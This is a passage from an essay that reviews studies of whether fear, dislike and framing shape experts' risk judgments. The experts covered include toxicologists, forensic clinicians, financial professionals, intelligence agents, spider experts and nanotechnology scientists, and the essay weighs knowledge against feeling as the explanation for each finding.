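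A more charitable explanation is that toxicologists who test products for a living may have seen more misleading positive results. Researchers often give animals enormous doses, and 86% of the British toxicologists thought that this can produce cancers by damaging cells in ways that wouldn't happen at ordinary exposures. If so, a positive result is less trustworthy than animal testing in general. The British survey also had a higher share of women among university toxicologists (38%) than among those in industry (23%), so some of the apparent effect of employer could be due to sex, and some of the apparent difference between men and women could be due to employer.

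Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company, who saw lower risks than British toxicologists did. Knowledge is a less convincing explanation here, because the managers presumably know less toxicology. Their ratings do fit Sjöberg's suggestion that people rate a risk as smaller when they are responsible for it, though the sample is small and comes from one company.

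Doctors and toxicologists also tended to give lower ratings than each other to the hazards closest to their own work. In the 2004 Canadian survey, doctors rated pesticides at 2.58 and toxicologists rated them at 2.14. Doctors gave lower ratings than toxicologists to vaccines (1.27 against 1.51) and medical X-rays (1.66 against 1.95). Either profession could be right about its own subject. But greater knowledge would explain the pattern only if each profession had found the hazards it knows best to be safer than outsiders think, and that coincidence is some reason to doubt the explanation. The doctors may also have been unusual, since the researchers sent questionnaires with 1,500 copies of a medical newsletter and only 75 doctors replied.

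Women toxicologists rated risks higher than men did in the British and Canadian surveys of the 1990s. In Britain, women were more likely than men to call the risk moderate or high for 27 of 29 hazards, and the gap was widest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. They were also less likely to think that carcinogens have a dose below which they have no effect. By 2004 the difference in risk ratings had disappeared, with averages of 2.71 for women and 2.67 for men, but that sample consisted mostly of doctors, so we can't tell whether toxicologists had changed.

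The researchers also compared each toxicologist's average rating of all the hazards with their worldviews, meaning general attitudes to authority, equality, technology and so on. Higher averages went with agreeing that people in authority tend to abuse their power, with a correlation of 0.27 in Britain and 0.25 in Canada. Other worldviews mattered less. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people. Distrust of authority is also not necessarily a feeling that distorts the estimate, because how dangerous a chemical is in practice depends partly on whether the authorities control it properly.

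It is harder to find a technical reason why toxicologists who gave one hazard a high rating tended to rate unrelated hazards highly too. Among the Canadians, ratings for nuclear power and street drugs had a correlation of 0.32, though knowing about reactors doesn't help anyone judge the risks of heroin. Some toxicologists must therefore have had a more anxious outlook than others, or been more willing to use the top of the scale.

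The opinions that went with high risk ratings were also much the same for toxicologists as for the public. Slovic and colleagues measured how strongly agreement with each of 26 statements was associated with high risk ratings in each group, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.84. This resembles what Sjöberg found for gene technology. The toxicologists gave lower ratings, but similar things seem to have made some people in each group more worried than others.

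### Thirty chemicals at a tiny dose

These divisions suggest that something besides shared training affects toxicologists' ratings, but employer and worldview are only rough proxies for feeling. Slovic, MacGregor, Malmfors and Purchase measured feeling directly. People know their study mainly through its authors' reviews. The 2003 review by Slovic and colleagues summarises it in one paragraph and cites it without a date.

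In the first task, members of the British Toxicological Society tended to give lower benefit ratings to hazards they rated as riskier, the inverse relation mentioned earlier. Their feelings about the hazards mediated this relation, meaning roughly that feelings accounted for it statistically.

In a second task, the same toxicologists gave a "quick intuitive rating", from bad to good, to each of 30 chemical items, including benzene, aspirin, second-hand smoke and dioxin in food. They then judged the risk from a very small exposure to each item, defined as less than one hundredth of the exposure that would begin to concern a regulatory agency.

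The more a toxicologist disliked a chemical, the riskier they tended to think a tiny amount of it was, and the relation was strong. Slovic and colleagues calculated the correlation between feeling and judged risk across the 30 items for each toxicologist. It was negative for 95 of the 97 respondents, with a median of −0.50. The researchers reasoned that there should have been little or no relation, and that all 30 items should have been judged low in risk, because the exposure was only a hundredth of the level where anybody would start to worry.

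Toxicologists whose risk and benefit ratings were strongly inversely related in the first task were also more likely to show a strong link between feeling and risk in the second. Slovic and colleagues concluded that toxicologists differ reliably in how much they rely on affect.

The design is clever because the dose is tiny. At ordinary exposures, people have good reason to rate benzene, which they dislike, as riskier than aspirin, since benzene causes leukaemia and aspirin relieves headaches. Reducing every exposure to a supposedly trivial level should remove the good reasons for the difference and leave only the feeling, though it is unclear how completely it does so.

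### What a dislike may contain

A toxicologist may dislike dioxin because she has spent years reading about what it does to rats, unlike an ordinary person who dislikes spiders. Her "bad" rating would then partly reflect what she knows, so it could predict her risk judgments even if she didn't use the feeling to make them.

The most obvious thing a toxicologist knows about a chemical is its potency, meaning how much harm a given amount does. A microgram of a potent poison is worse than a microgram of aspirin. If the researchers had asked about the same tiny amount of every chemical, potency alone could easily have produced a strong correlation between feelings and risk judgments. Instead, they asked about a hundredth of the dose at which each chemical begins to worry regulators, which is a much smaller amount for a potent chemical than for a weak one.

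This adjustment removes differences in potency only if regulators begin to worry at the same level of risk for every chemical, and if risk falls equally fast below that level. Toxicologists have reason to doubt the second condition. Some chemicals cause no harm below a threshold dose, but others may have no threshold, so that a hundredth of the dose still carries roughly a hundredth of the risk.

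Clara is an invented toxicologist judging five invented chemicals. She thinks two of them, a solvent and a cancer drug, damage DNA and have no threshold. At the level of exposure that would begin to concern a regulator, she expects the solvent to cause 1,000 extra cancers for every billion people exposed, and the drug to cause 500. She divides both numbers by 100 to estimate the risk at the tiny exposure she is judging. The other three chemicals have thresholds well above that exposure, so she puts their risk at zero.

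| Invented chemical | Clara's feeling, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good) | Threshold? | Extra cancers per billion people at the tiny exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial solvent | 1 | No | 10 |
| Rat poison | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| Food dye | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| Cancer drug | 4 | No | 5 |
| Sweetener | 5 | Yes | 0 |

The correlation between Clara's feeling and risk ratings is −0.53, slightly stronger than the median in the real study. But her feelings did not influence her risk ratings in the sense that matters for comparing experts with the public. If she became very fond of the solvent without changing her beliefs about what it does to DNA, she would still rate its risk at 10.

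The correlation was negative for 95 of 97 people, which rules out chance, but shared knowledge would produce that pattern as readily as shared feeling. If Clara's colleagues read the same journals, they would share most of her beliefs and probably many of her dislikes, and nearly all of them would show a negative correlation too.

A toxicologist could realistically hold Clara's beliefs about thresholds. In the 1994 survey of the same society, 76% of toxicologists thought that carcinogens that don't damage DNA have a threshold. Only 32% thought that carcinogens that do damage DNA have one, and 59% thought they don't. Most of the profession therefore believed that some chemicals remain slightly risky at doses where others are harmless. The survey also found that 31% disagreed that Britain regulated chemical risks sufficiently. A toxicologist who thinks that the level at which regulators become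 concerned about dioxin is far too high has a reason to be uneasy even at a hundredth of that level.

### How much can knowledge explain?

The riskiest exposure in Clara's table gives a person a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer. She should therefore put all five chemicals at the bottom of an ordinary rating scale, which doesn't need separate categories for a risk that small and no risk. Her ratings would then not vary, so there would be no correlation to explain.

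So it matters a great deal how high the real toxicologists' ratings were. The review describes the judged risk of a tiny exposure as "high" when feeling was strongly negative, but gives no average ratings. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between ratings, so −0.50 could come from toxicologists who rated the exposures between 1.0 and 1.3 on a seven-point scale, or from toxicologists who rated dioxin 6 and aspirin 1. Fine distinctions based on knowledge could explain the small differences, but the large ones would be hard to explain without feeling, unless the toxicologists had misread the question.

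It's quite possible that some toxicologists misread the question. Someone working through 30 items may stop thinking about the one-hundredth dose and answer how dangerous the chemical is. She may also want her answer about benzene to be consistent with having marked it as bad on the previous page. These would be faults in the study rather than good reasons for the pattern, but they wouldn't show that feeling influences a toxicologist who is thinking properly about a dose.

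The link between the two tasks is the best argument for the affect interpretation, because it suggests that the researchers found a stable tendency in people and not just a fact about chemicals. But other stable tendencies, such as answering carefully, could also produce this link. Suppose two toxicologists hold identical opinions, but one fills in the questionnaire more carefully. Random slips usually weaken correlations, so the careful one will tend to show a stronger inverse relation in the first task and a stronger link between feeling and risk in the second. This would be a poor reason to conclude that she relies more on her feelings. A habit of using "risky" to mean "bad" would also carry over from one task to the other.

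The mediation result has a similar weakness. If a toxicologist rates how good a chemical is by weighing its benefits against its risks, her rating will be closely related to both. The rating could then account statistically for the connection between risk and benefit judgments, even though it came after them.

Still, given the reading experiments by Finucane, Efendic and their colleagues, it would be surprising if feeling played no part. The British toxicologists would not have expected it of themselves, since 91% agreed in the 1994 survey that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgments. Yet 27.5% said they wouldn't drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen at levels below regulatory concern. They could refuse the water without thinking it dangerous, because bottled water is cheap, but this is a strange precaution for people who believe risk depends on dose.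 The most reasonable reading of the small-exposure study is that toxicologists' feelings and risk judgments are related even when the dose is small enough that they should diverge, and that knowledge explains some unknown part of the connection.

### Same facts, different feelings

A better study could separate toxicologists' feelings from their beliefs about toxicity. Researchers could ask each toxicologist, on another day, whether each chemical has a threshold and how much risk remains at the tiny exposure. They could then compare her risk ratings only for chemicals she believes are equally harmless, which for Clara are the rat poison, the food dye and the sweetener. If she still rated the rat poison as riskier than the sweetener, her beliefs about their toxicity could not be the reason. This check would be cheap, but it would miss any influence of feeling on the beliefs themselves. For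 example, people may be quicker to doubt that a disliked chemical has a threshold.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could tell half of a group of toxicologists that an invented compound is an ingredient in tear gas, and the other half that it is an ingredient in a treatment for burns. The descriptions would otherwise be identical, including the tests and their results, so that nobody could infer that the medicine had passed stricter tests. All the toxicologists would then judge the risk of the same tiny exposure. If those who read about tear gas gave higher ratings, feeling would be the most likely cause.

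The British and Canadian surveys did part of this, for a different purpose. Both gave toxicologists a summary of two-year experiments in which rats and mice breathed bromoethane, an industrial chemical that the summary called only "Chemical B". The toxicologists judged how strong the evidence was that it caused cancer in male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. Because they all had the same data and a name that meant nothing to them, they couldn't draw on an existing dislike of the chemical or private knowledge of it.

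They still disagreed widely. A panel from the US National Toxicology Program had already classified the evidence, and only eight of the 312 British toxicologists agreed with it on all four groups of animals. For male mice, the panel had called the evidence equivocal, while 64% of the toxicologists thought there was some evidence or clear evidence of cancer. We would not expect this if fondness for chemicals were leading toxicologists to explain tumours away.

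Toxicologists who gave high ratings to hazards such as nuclear waste and alcohol found Chemical B only slightly more worrying than their colleagues did, though the difference was in the direction expected if general outlook shaped technical judgment. In Britain, toxicologists' average hazard rating correlated at 0.14 with thinking that Chemical B was a likely human carcinogen, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. It was similarly weakly related to whether they would accept one part per billion of the chemical in indoor air, a concentration 100,000 times lower than the lowest one given to the animals. In Canada the corresponding correlations were 0.19 and 0.24. British toxicologists' years of experimental work predicted their reading of the evidence about as well as their hazard ratings did, and those with more experience tended to see stronger evidence of cancer.

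The Canadian survey also found that women, and people who thought nuclear power very risky, tended to see stronger evidence of cancer in the animal data. The safety of nuclear power has no bearing on whether an animal has a tumour, so the second link looks like a sign of feeling. But these results come from a procedure that searches many possible predictors and keeps those that fit the data, which often turns up flukes. The procedure also linked trust in authority to seeing stronger evidence of cancer, although everywhere else in the survey distrust of authority went with higher risk ratings.

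The weak correlations for Chemical B can't be compared directly with the −0.50 in the small-exposure study, because they describe differences between people judging one chemical, whereas the −0.50 describes differences between 30 chemicals in one person's judgment. The code name also removed the feelings that matter most for this question, such as a dislike of dioxin that a toxicologist may have held for 20 years.

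## Can presentation or mood move the judgments of other specialists?

The surveys of toxicologists could show that feelings and risk judgments are correlated, but not that one changes the other. Experiments on other specialists can test this more directly. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) reports several with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose work includes judging whether patients will be violent after they leave hospital.

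In one experiment, clinicians read another expert's assessment of a patient called Mr Jones. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and others read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. According to the 2003 review by Slovic and colleagues, 41% of the first group would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of the second. When the risk was given as 10 in 100 or 10%, clinicians who read the frequency also called Mr Jones more dangerous.

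Both groups were given the same odds, so those who refused weren't responding to a higher risk. The review attributes the difference to the frightening images that frequencies evoke. In follow-up studies, a 10% or 20% chance led people to imagine one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while the equivalent frequency led them to imagine violent patients, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". On this account, the fear caused by those images makes the patient seem more dangerous.

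The review doesn't say whether the people who described these images were clinicians, and experienced clinicians might picture something different. Something other than fear could also explain the effect. The phrase "20 out of every 100 patients" may remind a clinician that if she discharges everyone like Mr Jones, about a fifth of them will hurt somebody. Clinicians at a hospital that sees hundreds of such patients have good reason to think this way.

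Laypeople respond to frequencies in a similar way. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Yamagishi in which people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, although the second is almost twice as deadly. In another study, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean, and many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance. The feeling changed their choice but not their belief about the odds, and the same may be true of the clinicians who refused to discharge Mr Jones.

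### Vivid descriptions and answer scales

In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues tested the imagery explanation on 226 experienced clinical psychologists with a professional interest in forensic work. If frequencies work by making violence easier to picture, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Both made clinicians more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities.

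This supports the imagery explanation, unless the vivid description also made the violence sound worse, which would have given clinicians a good reason for caution. Only the clinicians in forensic facilities responded, which is surprising, since we might expect familiarity with dangerous patients to make people less sensitive to wording. They may have found violence easier to picture because they had seen more of it. They may also have had more to lose from a bad discharge, and so paid more attention to anything that reminded them of one. Either way, they were making a decision about a patient rather than estimating what he would do.

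Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 clinicians replied. They read case summaries and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more small values to choose from. Teaching them how to make such judgments did not remove the effect.

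Suppose one scale offers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, while another offers 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. A clinician with only a rough sense that the patient is fairly safe might choose the third option on either scale. She would then answer 20% on the first and 2% on the second, although she felt the same about the patient both times. These scales are invented, but they show how presentation alone can change a stated probability. The finding about response scales is therefore more relevant to extinction figures than the finding about Mr Jones, because extinction figures are also stated probabilities and can also depend on how the question is worded.

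The imagery explanation fits least well with the estimates of clinicians who answered in frequencies. If frequencies evoke frightening images, and fear raises estimates, these clinicians should have given higher numbers than those who answered in probabilities. Their numbers were lower on average. However, among patients given the same number, those rated on a frequency scale were judged to pose a higher risk.

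Slovic and colleagues say that images explain why clinicians reacted differently to the two formats, but the second result could follow from the first. Suppose two clinicians both think a patient poses a medium risk. One translates this into 30% on a probability scale, and the other into 20 out of 100 on a frequency scale. A third clinician thinks a different patient poses a low risk and translates this into 20%. If we compare only the two answers of 20, the clinician who used a frequency seems more worried, but the format changed only how the clinicians translated their judgments into numbers. This can't explain the difference over Mr Jones, because those clinicians didn't choose the number. But it means the experiments don't clearly show that fear raises a clinician's own estimate.

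### Financial professionals

In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015) tried to change how people felt before taking a risk, rather than how the risk was described. They recruited 162 professionals at a financial trade fair, including advisers, traders and analysts. About half saw a chart of an invented stock market that kept rising and answered questions about how they would invest in a boom. The others saw a falling market and answered questions about a bust.

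Everyone then had 200 Swiss francs (about $220) to divide between a safe account that paid no interest and a gamble that would either return two and a half times the stake or lose it. One in five people, chosen at random, would be paid. In one version of the gamble, an instructor would draw a ball from a box that held one red and one yellow, and yellow would win. Everyone could see the odds were even, so each franc they gambled would return 1.25 francs on average. The boom group gambled 57.7% of the money and the bust group 45.2%.

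The second version used a box with an unknown mix of balls. People decided how much to gamble, then guessed the share of winning balls. The table gives the effect of the bust chart after adjusting for age, sex, financial knowledge and how often people traded.

| What the researchers measured | Bust group compared with boom group |
|---|---|
| Fear, from 0 to 6 | 0.47 higher |
| Share gambled when the odds were known | 11.9 percentage points lower |
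| Share gambled when the odds were unknown | 7.8 percentage points lower |
| Guessed share of winning balls | 2.8 percentage points lower (not significant) |
| General optimism, from 0 to 6 | 0.22 higher (not significant) |

The bust group was more frightened and took fewer risks, but its expectations did not clearly change. Cohn and colleagues also asked whether the Swiss stock market would rise over the next two years and whether people expected to lose their jobs within six months. The chart had no clear effect on those answers either, although a falling market is much more relevant to those questions than to a box of balls.

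Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing whether fear changes an expert's credence, and fear had no detectable effect. But the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The results for the winning balls are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 1.5. A change of several points would matter a great deal for someone who would otherwise have said 10%, as Anna and Ben did about human extinction.

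It is also unclear how much of the change in risk-taking came from fear. Among people who saw the same chart, those who scored one point higher on the fear scale gambled about 2.7 percentage points less on average. The bust chart raised fear by about half a point, so measured fear accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the total reduction in gambling of roughly 10 points. Cohn and colleagues point out that emotions are hard to measure precisely, so the true share could be larger. But people had just explained how they would invest in a bust, and rehearsing caution might also have made them gamble less.

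To test fear more directly, the researchers threatened people with painful electric shocks while they chose how much to gamble. In the first half of the experiment, people gambled 50.8% of their money when they expected painful shocks and 54.5% when they expected mild ones. In the second half, when they knew more about the odds, they gambled 44.0% and 48.7%. The shocks gave no information about whether a gamble would pay off, so this is good evidence that feeling can influence a choice. But the participants were 41 university students, and professionals might not have reacted the same way.

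In *Countercyclical risk aversion*, König-Kersting and Trautmann (2018) later tested whether the trade-fair result held for students. They found that the boom or bust did not affect investments or cause a systematic emotional reaction, and that students who were more afraid did not invest differently.

The original result may still hold for financial professionals, because the replication didn't include any. König-Kersting and Trautmann describe their results as adding to the evidence that professionals and non-professionals behave differently. A falling market may frighten people whose jobs depend on it but not students. If so, expertise would have made the professionals more susceptible. That would fit the finding that professionals with more financial knowledge, and those who traded more often, reacted at least as strongly as their colleagues.

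But the original result could also have been a fluke. It came from a single sample, and the main effects were not strong enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The student sample showed no link between fear and investment, which is also a problem for the wider theory because the people threatened with shocks were students too. The shocks may have worked because they caused much stronger fear than a chart could. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with another group of professionals to find out whether the trade fair result was real.

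### Intelligence agents

*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2013) compared intelligence agents with college students and with adults who had finished college. The researchers gave everyone 30 problems in which the options involved either gains or losses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, the 36 agents came from an unnamed federal agency.

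The best-known problem of this kind concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, people choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other, they choose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but most people choose the certain option when the options are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

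The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults also showed smaller framing effects than the agents. Differences other than experience could explain the agents' larger effects, but experience didn't make them immune to framing.

Reyna and colleagues think the wording affects choices because people reduce each option to its simplest meaning, or gist, rather than because it feels unpleasant to choose an option in which 400 people certainly die. When the question is about lives saved, saving some people is better than perhaps saving none, so people favour the certain option. When it is about deaths, perhaps nobody dying is better than some people dying, so they favour the gamble. On this view, people rely more on gist as they gain experience, which improves their performance overall but makes them more prone to error when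 two descriptions with the same consequences have different gists.

*High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which researchers deleted the part of the gamble that mentioned saving nobody. People were then often indifferent between the options, even though the deleted part could be inferred from what remained. This is some evidence that the contrast between "some" and "none" produces the effect. However, the deletion also removes the mention of a grim outcome, so it may weaken feeling as well as change the gist.

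The 2025 study tested 259 certified public accountants and 648 students with one problem about a disease and one about business. The accountants showed framing effects too, and these were no smaller for the business problem, even though business was their own field. If fear of disease caused the effects, we would expect them to be smaller for the business problem. People can have feelings about losing money, but they presumably dread it less than a disease that kills hundreds of people.

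Some researchers doubt that framing effects are errors. Someone who reads that a programme will save 200 people might reasonably infer that it could save more, in which case the two versions don't describe the same outcome. Reyna and her colleagues reply that people who interpret the versions as equivalent still show the effect. The accountants' instructions also stated that all the numbers were exact, which makes it less reasonable to infer that the programme could save more people.

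The framing studies therefore show that wording influences experts' choices, but not whether feeling plays a part. They provide even less evidence about experts' estimates, because the questions supplied all the probabilities. An agent could choose a different option without changing her view of how likely anything was.

### Spider experts

Few studies compare fearful people with experts on a question that has a correct answer. *Do we see what we feel?* (2025) asked 58 people who were very afraid of spiders, 59 spider experts and 52 controls to estimate the sizes of spiders, butterflies and wasps in pictures.

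The fearful people overestimated the size of the spiders but not of the butterflies, so they weren't bad at judging size in general. The control group judged the two kinds of animal similarly. The experts were relatively accurate about all the animals. These results match the popular picture of cool experts and frightened laypeople better than anything in the studies of clinicians, financial professionals or intelligence agents. The participants also made estimates instead of choices, though they estimated size, not probability.

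The researchers interpret the results as showing that emotion contributes more than expertise to biased perception. The control group gives some support to this. Its members had no special knowledge, yet they also did not exaggerate spiders relative to butterflies, so lack of expertise was evidently not enough to produce the fearful group's error.

But the study compared existing groups and didn't change how afraid anyone was. Fear may have made the spiders look larger, or people who see spiders as larger may be more likely to become afraid of them. The experts also knew more than the fearful group and were presumably less afraid, so we can't tell which difference kept their estimates accurate. Testing spider experts who are afraid of spiders would help, but there may not be many of them.

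The experts' accuracy is also some evidence that fondness has little effect on size estimates. People who choose to study spiders probably like them more than most of us do. If liking lowered size estimates, as it may lower risk estimates, the experts should have underestimated the spiders, but they apparently didn't by much. However, a spider expert can check her impression of an animal's size with a ruler, and the picture in front of her leaves much less room for feeling than a question about whether a reactor will fail.

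## Does expertise still help when a hazard is new and poorly understood?

The experts in *Rating the Risks* mostly rated hazards whose death tolls were on record, and spider experts can measure spiders. Perhaps experts set their feelings aside when they have facts to use, but rely on them when they don't. If so, finding that feelings have little influence on mountain climbing experts' estimates of its risk would tell us little about experts on a technology that nobody understands yet.

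### Abortion and stem cells

Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, tested this idea most directly. They distinguished between what a person knows and what scientists know. Training can teach a doctor only what others have already found out about surgery. In four studies, they asked people about the risks and benefits of hazards ranging from investments to uses of stem cell research, and looked for the inverse relation between the two.

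In three studies with 467 participants in total, technical expertise helped people avoid the inverse relation when science understood the consequences well, as with abortion, but not when the hazard was new and poorly understood, as with stem cell research. Sokołowska and Śleboda (2017) describe the studies, in Polish, in *Zależność odwrotna*.

The type of question mattered too. In one of the three studies, laypeople judged five ways of producing energy. Their feelings influenced their general judgments of risk and benefit but not their judgments of specific consequences. This makes sense because someone asked how risky nuclear power is must first decide what to count, and she can easily do that based on a general impression. She has less choice about what to count when asked how many people a particular kind of accident would kill.

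In the Polish paper, judgments also followed feeling when a subject evoked strong emotion, either because people were personally involved or because it was controversial. This matters for catastrophes, because knowledge would then protect experts from the influence of feeling only on calm subjects. The result for abortion, an emotional subject, is hard to reconcile with this unless the experts found it less upsetting than other people do.

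Abortion and stem cell research also differ in many ways besides how well science understands them, so comparing the two can't show that scientific ignorance made the difference. Even if ignorance did make the difference, feeling need not be the reason. Suppose several doctors are judging a new treatment that uses stem cells to repair damaged hearts. The better scientists can control what the cells turn into, the more healthy muscle patients will gain and the fewer of them will develop tumours. Doctors who are confident about that control will expect high benefits and low risks, while doubtful doctors will expect the reverse. Their estimates of risk and benefit will be inversely related even if none of them has any feelings about stem cells. With an old operation, hospitals have counted the successes and the complications separately, so the two estimates don't depend on a single unknown.

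A Swedish survey gives another reason not to treat the inverse relation as a measure of feeling. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) asked 3,228 people about five technologies, including vaccines, pesticides and gene technology for stem cells. They expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to be less prone to the inverse relation. Instead, the 635 people they classed as high on this trait showed the inverse relation, while the 500 they classed as low tended to rate riskier technologies as more beneficial. Unless people who enjoy effortful thinking are also unusually emotional about these technologies, the inverse relation must sometimes come from considered opinion.

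### Familiar and unfamiliar shares

Investments make a cleaner test, because an inverse relation between risk and return is usually a mistake there. Investors generally won't hold a risky share unless they expect it to pay more than a safe one, so risk and expected return tend to rise together. According to Slovic and colleagues, Ganzach found that analysts expected higher returns from riskier stocks when the stocks were familiar. With unfamiliar stocks, they seemed to base both judgments on their overall attitude to the stock. They expected the stocks they thought good to have high returns and low risks. *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception* points out that judging from an overall attitude produces a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived return, whatever the true relation is.

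The explanation that worked for stem cells is less convincing here. An analyst might believe a company is well run and infer that its shares are both safer and more profitable. But if other investors can see the company is well run, they will already have pushed up the share price, which lowers the return for anyone who buys now. An analyst who barely knows the company has little reason to think she has noticed something they missed. A global attitude is a better explanation, although it could be an opinion with very little feeling in it.

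However, these stocks were unfamiliar only to the analysts judging them. Other people knew the companies well, and the analysts could have read the accounts. Ganzach's result therefore applies to experts judging something outside their own knowledge, which can easily happen when a question covers many fields. An AI researcher asked whether an engineered pandemic could kill everybody is in a similar position, since virologists know relevant things that she doesn't.

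### Data and feedback

Wright and colleagues' account of learnability partly explains why knowledge might keep feeling out of a judgment. They study whether experts are accurate, and in particular whether they are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives.

American weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. They have a lot of data, including the output of statistical models, they practise stating probabilities, and they soon find out whether it rained. For some kinds of weather, their own forecasts have been more accurate than those produced by the statistical techniques available to them.

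Feedback can correct for a weather forecaster's feelings even if she doesn't know they are affecting her forecasts. Suppose dark clouds make her gloomy, and on 100 such days she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, but it rains on only 50 of them. Once she sees the record, she can lower her forecasts for similar days. She might blame a faulty model or never think about the cause, but the lower forecasts will reduce the effect of her gloom either way. An expert without such a record may be just as gloomy and never discover that her estimates are too high.

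Feedback is not always enough to make people's estimates accurate. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands every week, but when researchers asked them how often certain types of hand come up, they were no better calibrated than anyone else, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. In other jobs, people's own actions distort the feedback. Wright and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn about a busy waiter who decides which customers look mean and gives them poor service. They leave small tips, which seems to prove him right, though his poor service may have been the cause.

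Feedback may also take too long. A life insurance underwriter might wait 20 years to learn that she misjudged an applicant, so trainees are graded on how closely they agree with senior colleagues. This may help explain why underwriters did only slightly better than students. Such training can pass on a profession's shared feelings as easily as its knowledge.

Wright and colleagues argue that experts judge well when their field is learnable and the question is one they are used to answering. If either condition fails, they expect experts to be about as inaccurate as the public and to use similar mental short-cuts. They therefore doubt experts' estimates of rare hazards, and note that experts may get no feedback at all on the risk of a major nuclear accident. In their example, experts in the early 1990s judged how likely people were to catch mad cow disease from beef, and the deaths that followed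 did not match their predictions well. Experts on animal minds have a similar problem with anecdotes about clever animals, because nobody can check what the animal was thinking. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* concludes that they interpret such stories no better than laypeople do.

If an expert can't learn from feedback, feeling could influence her estimate without anyone noticing. But she may instead copy her colleagues, reason from a poor analogy or pick a round number, so we need other evidence to tell whether feeling influenced her.

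When nobody can compare forecasts with outcomes, Wright and colleagues recommend at least checking that the forecasts are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A forecaster who thinks a disaster is more likely to happen by 2050 than by 2100 has made a mistake that we can spot without waiting for either date. But coherent forecasts can still be wrong. A frightened forecaster could double her estimates for both dates and remain coherent.

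### Nanotechnology in the 2000s

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules and atoms, was new in the 2000s. Companies were already selling products that contained silver nanoparticles, but there had been little systematic research on the risks.

For *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (2007), Siegrist, Keller and colleagues gave 375 laypeople and 46 experts in Switzerland short descriptions of 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other applications. The laypeople saw greater risks than the experts, though both groups thought asbestos much riskier than any use of nanotechnology. In both groups, average risk ratings depended on how dreadful each use seemed and on trust in government agencies.

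This contrasts with *Rating the Risks*, in which dread had no relation to experts' risk ratings. The difference is what we would expect if dread matters to experts mainly when they have no death toll to go by. But the experts may also have dreaded the uses they had good reason to think dangerous. When Siegrist and colleagues looked at individual experts instead of averages, confidence in government agencies was an important predictor of perceived risk. It is sensible to consider the agencies, since competent checks make a product safer, but the finding also suggests that experts who lacked data on the particles were relying partly on their opinion of the authorities.

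A larger American comparison, *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007), surveyed 363 of the most cited nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post and 1,015 adults by telephone, using the same wording. The scientists were more optimistic about the benefits and less worried about five of seven risks: loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots. However, they were more worried than the public about the other two, that nanotechnology would cause pollution and new health problems.

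What the scientists knew explains the two exceptions better than a general fondness for nanotechnology, which should have made them less worried than the public about all seven risks. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists and regulators had been discussing the shortage of safety research, while newspapers had mostly reported good news. Scheufele told TechNewsWorld that scientists weren't claiming there were problems: "They're saying, 'we don't know. The research hasn't been done.'" So expertise still helped when the hazard was poorly understood, because the experts knew which questions nobody had answered, although they couldn't tell from it how worried to be about those questions.

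In a 2010 survey of 404 American and Canadian specialists, experts with different jobs gave different answers (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, *Scientists versus Regulators*, 2014). Some developed nanomaterials, some studied their effects on health and the environment, and others worked for regulators or government research institutes.

| View of nanotechnology overall | Developers | Health and environment researchers | Government scientists and regulators |
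|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits somewhat or greatly outweigh risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |

This fits the suggestion that people who build a technology tend to see less risk in it than people who guard against its dangers. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of those roles, because 89% of the developers were men, compared with 60% and 65% of the other groups, and most developers were physical scientists rather than biologists. Knowledge could also explain some of the gap, since toxicologists know more about what particles do to cells. Still, experts who saw more risk in other technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified food, also tended to see more in nanotechnology. This suggests that a general outlook played a part, as it did with the toxicologists' ratings of nuclear power and street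 drugs.

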